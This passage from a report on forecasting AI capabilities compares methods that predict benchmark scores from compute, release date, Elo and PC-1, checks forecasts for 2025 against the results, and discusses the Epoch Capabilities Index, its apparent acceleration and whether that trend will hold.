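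One measure of ability is PC-1, a weighted average of benchmark scores that is similar to the main ability in Ruan and colleagues' work. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Under the standard Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. A rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, but unlike a benchmark score, it has no ceiling.

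The researchers backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the scores of the next, then repeated the process with more groups in the fit. The table gives the root mean squared error for frontier models, in percentage points. This measure gives extra weight to large misses, so it isn't directly comparable with the average errors of the compute-based backtests described earlier.

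| Method | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate methods start from the release date. The best available model improves fairly steadily, and the date reflects both growth in compute and better methods. When the researchers predicted the scores of all models instead of only the best, the date did worse than compute (an error of 14.6 points against 10.2). Developers release weak and strong models in the same month, so the date is a poor guide to any one model's score.

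The ranking of the methods is uncertain because there were few frontier models to test, and some test periods lasted only two months. The researchers used the date and Elo for their real forecasts, even though PC-1 had done slightly better, because PC-1 requires benchmark scores that many frontier models lack.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

In February 2025, the researchers forecast January 2026 scores on three agentic tests, with separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Elicitation is the effort put into the prompts, tools and software around a model, and it can change scores substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple software and 62% with the best public system.

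The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, also asked 421 people to forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results. The table shows both kinds of forecast alongside those results, using the high-elicitation forecasts where they exist.

| Test | Date and Elo | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
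| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | – | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts score 1) | 0.73 (low elicitation) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecasts are the right ones to compare with published records because the researchers fitted them to the best published results. These forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists the same developer-reported score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

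The low-elicitation forecasts were 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. They assumed the researchers' own software and a limit of 50 messages per task, so developers' published scores aren't a fair test of them. The RE-Bench forecast is also hard to judge, because the score of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and the forecast was based on METR's results, which involved little elicitation.

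The researchers expected the best RE-Bench score to reach 1 around December 2026, about a year later than it did. Their 95% interval contained the true date but ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the survey median and the high-elicitation forecast were within 4 points of each other and missed in the same direction. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that they were accurate, probably because both relied on largely the same past scores.

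The survey's largest miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI draws two likely reasons from the explanations that a few dozen people gave for their answers. Some expected the test to be hard, so they didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected developers to avoid reporting high scores, because these might suggest that a model was dangerous.

The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced a large gain by its o3 model while the survey was open. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it, so combining them cancelled much of the error.

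The forecast error on OSWorld roughly doubled, from about 6 points to 13, when Epoch AI revised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, after many people had made their forecasts.

Some respondents gave 80% intervals as well as single figures. The share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified and averaged 81% over the five tests. That average suggests good calibration, but it rests on only five outcomes, because the more than one hundred intervals for each test were all checked against the same result. Most respondents were AI Digest readers who expected rapid progress, and another group might have done worse.

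### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecast for one benchmark becomes less useful once models approach its ceiling. The ECI avoids this problem by placing many benchmarks on one scale. In the method Ho and colleagues describe, each benchmark has its own S-curve relating scores to the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They fitted these curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. The method can compare two models tested on different benchmarks if overlapping results from other models link those benchmarks. The published index uses a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

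The index's growth sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

The arrival of reasoning models and the wider use of reinforcement learning likely caused the acceleration, but the timing fits only roughly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated change in the index. The detection method is also prone to false positives. When Ho and colleagues tried it on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time.

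Other evidence makes it less likely that the apparent acceleration is a false alarm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four capability measures showed strong evidence of faster progress, and two separate straight lines predicted each of those three best.

Since then, the trend has been steady. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the rate of improvement at 15.5 points a year in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. Using the September 2026 edition of the index, Epoch AI reports 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

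That edition also allows a simple backtest. A straight line through the six reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and August 2025, from o1-mini to GPT-5, rises by 14.0 points a year. Here is how it does on the next seven record-setters:

| Model | Release | Line | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.6 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.2 | 153.1 |
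| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 157.3 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.4 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.2 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.0 | 162.5 |

The average error is about 1 point, or less than a month of progress. A forecaster in August 2025 might not have done quite as well, because these values come from a later edition of the index. Epoch AI re-estimates the index as it adds benchmarks, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven additions in one batch.

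A small error in forecasting the index can mean a large error on a particular test. Epoch AI's figures give GPT-5 nano an index value of 138.8 and a FrontierMath score of 8%, and GPT-5 mini an index value of 142.0 and a score of 19%, a slope of about 0.31 logits per index point. If the slope were the same around 50%, an error of 1 index point would shift a forecast of 50% by about 8 percentage points. Two models give only a rough estimate of the slope, but a forecaster would need some way to convert index values into test scores, and the conversion would add its own error.

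### Whether the trend will hold

The case for relying on the aggregate trend is that it has held through many changes in models and developers. An index also averages out some of the surprises on single tests, such as the rising boundary for mathematics that Zhang and colleagues found, and it doesn't require compute figures. Compute is easier to estimate for open-weight models, but they have averaged 8 index points behind the closed frontier since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a curve fitted to them would have to be extended to reach the frontier.

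But the same method would have failed badly a year earlier. Five models, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set the record between March 2023 and June 2024. A line fitted to their scores predicts 131 for GPT-5's release date, with a 95% prediction interval of 124 to 138, but GPT-5 scored 150. Even at 8 points a year, the faster rate that Epoch AI gets from a longer series, the forecast would have been 139. Ho and colleagues describe the shortfall in their own extrapolation from September 2024 as slight, and note that they deliberately chose the least favourable starting date.

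The interval was too narrow because it allowed for scatter around the line and uncertainty in its slope, but not for a change in the slope. An interval fitted to the models since September 2024 has the same flaw. For Claude Fable 5, it would have run from 156 to 168 and contained the true value, but only because the pace stayed the same.

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works better for tasks that models can already do to some extent than for tasks they can't do at all. A well-known 2016 list of what AI could do mentioned neither programming nor mathematics, so it contained no trend in either to extrapolate. Erdil expects further sudden gains like the one from answer-time compute, and suggests estimating how hard a task is from the resources the human brain needs for it. Such estimates could help with long-range questions, but they are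 too imprecise to predict next year's score on a benchmark.

*General capability* argues that the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions, and that people build benchmarks in response to existing models. An apparent acceleration may therefore partly reflect which tests exist. This is a stronger objection to reading the index as a measure of intelligence than to using it to forecast scores on similar tests.

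The rate of progress may be changing again. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's rate of progress had about doubled, though METR also said that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. If the whole frontier sped up from 14 points a year to 28, a forecast based on the old rate would be 14 points too low after one year.

A forecaster can allow for a change of pace by giving it some probability. In the backtest from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, ten months ahead, the standard error of the forecast is 2.2 points if the trend continues. Adding a 10% chance that the pace doubles straight after GPT-5 and a 10% chance that it halves would raise the standard deviation of the forecast to 4.7 points. These probabilities have to come from judgement, because one clear change of pace since 2023 is not enough to estimate them.
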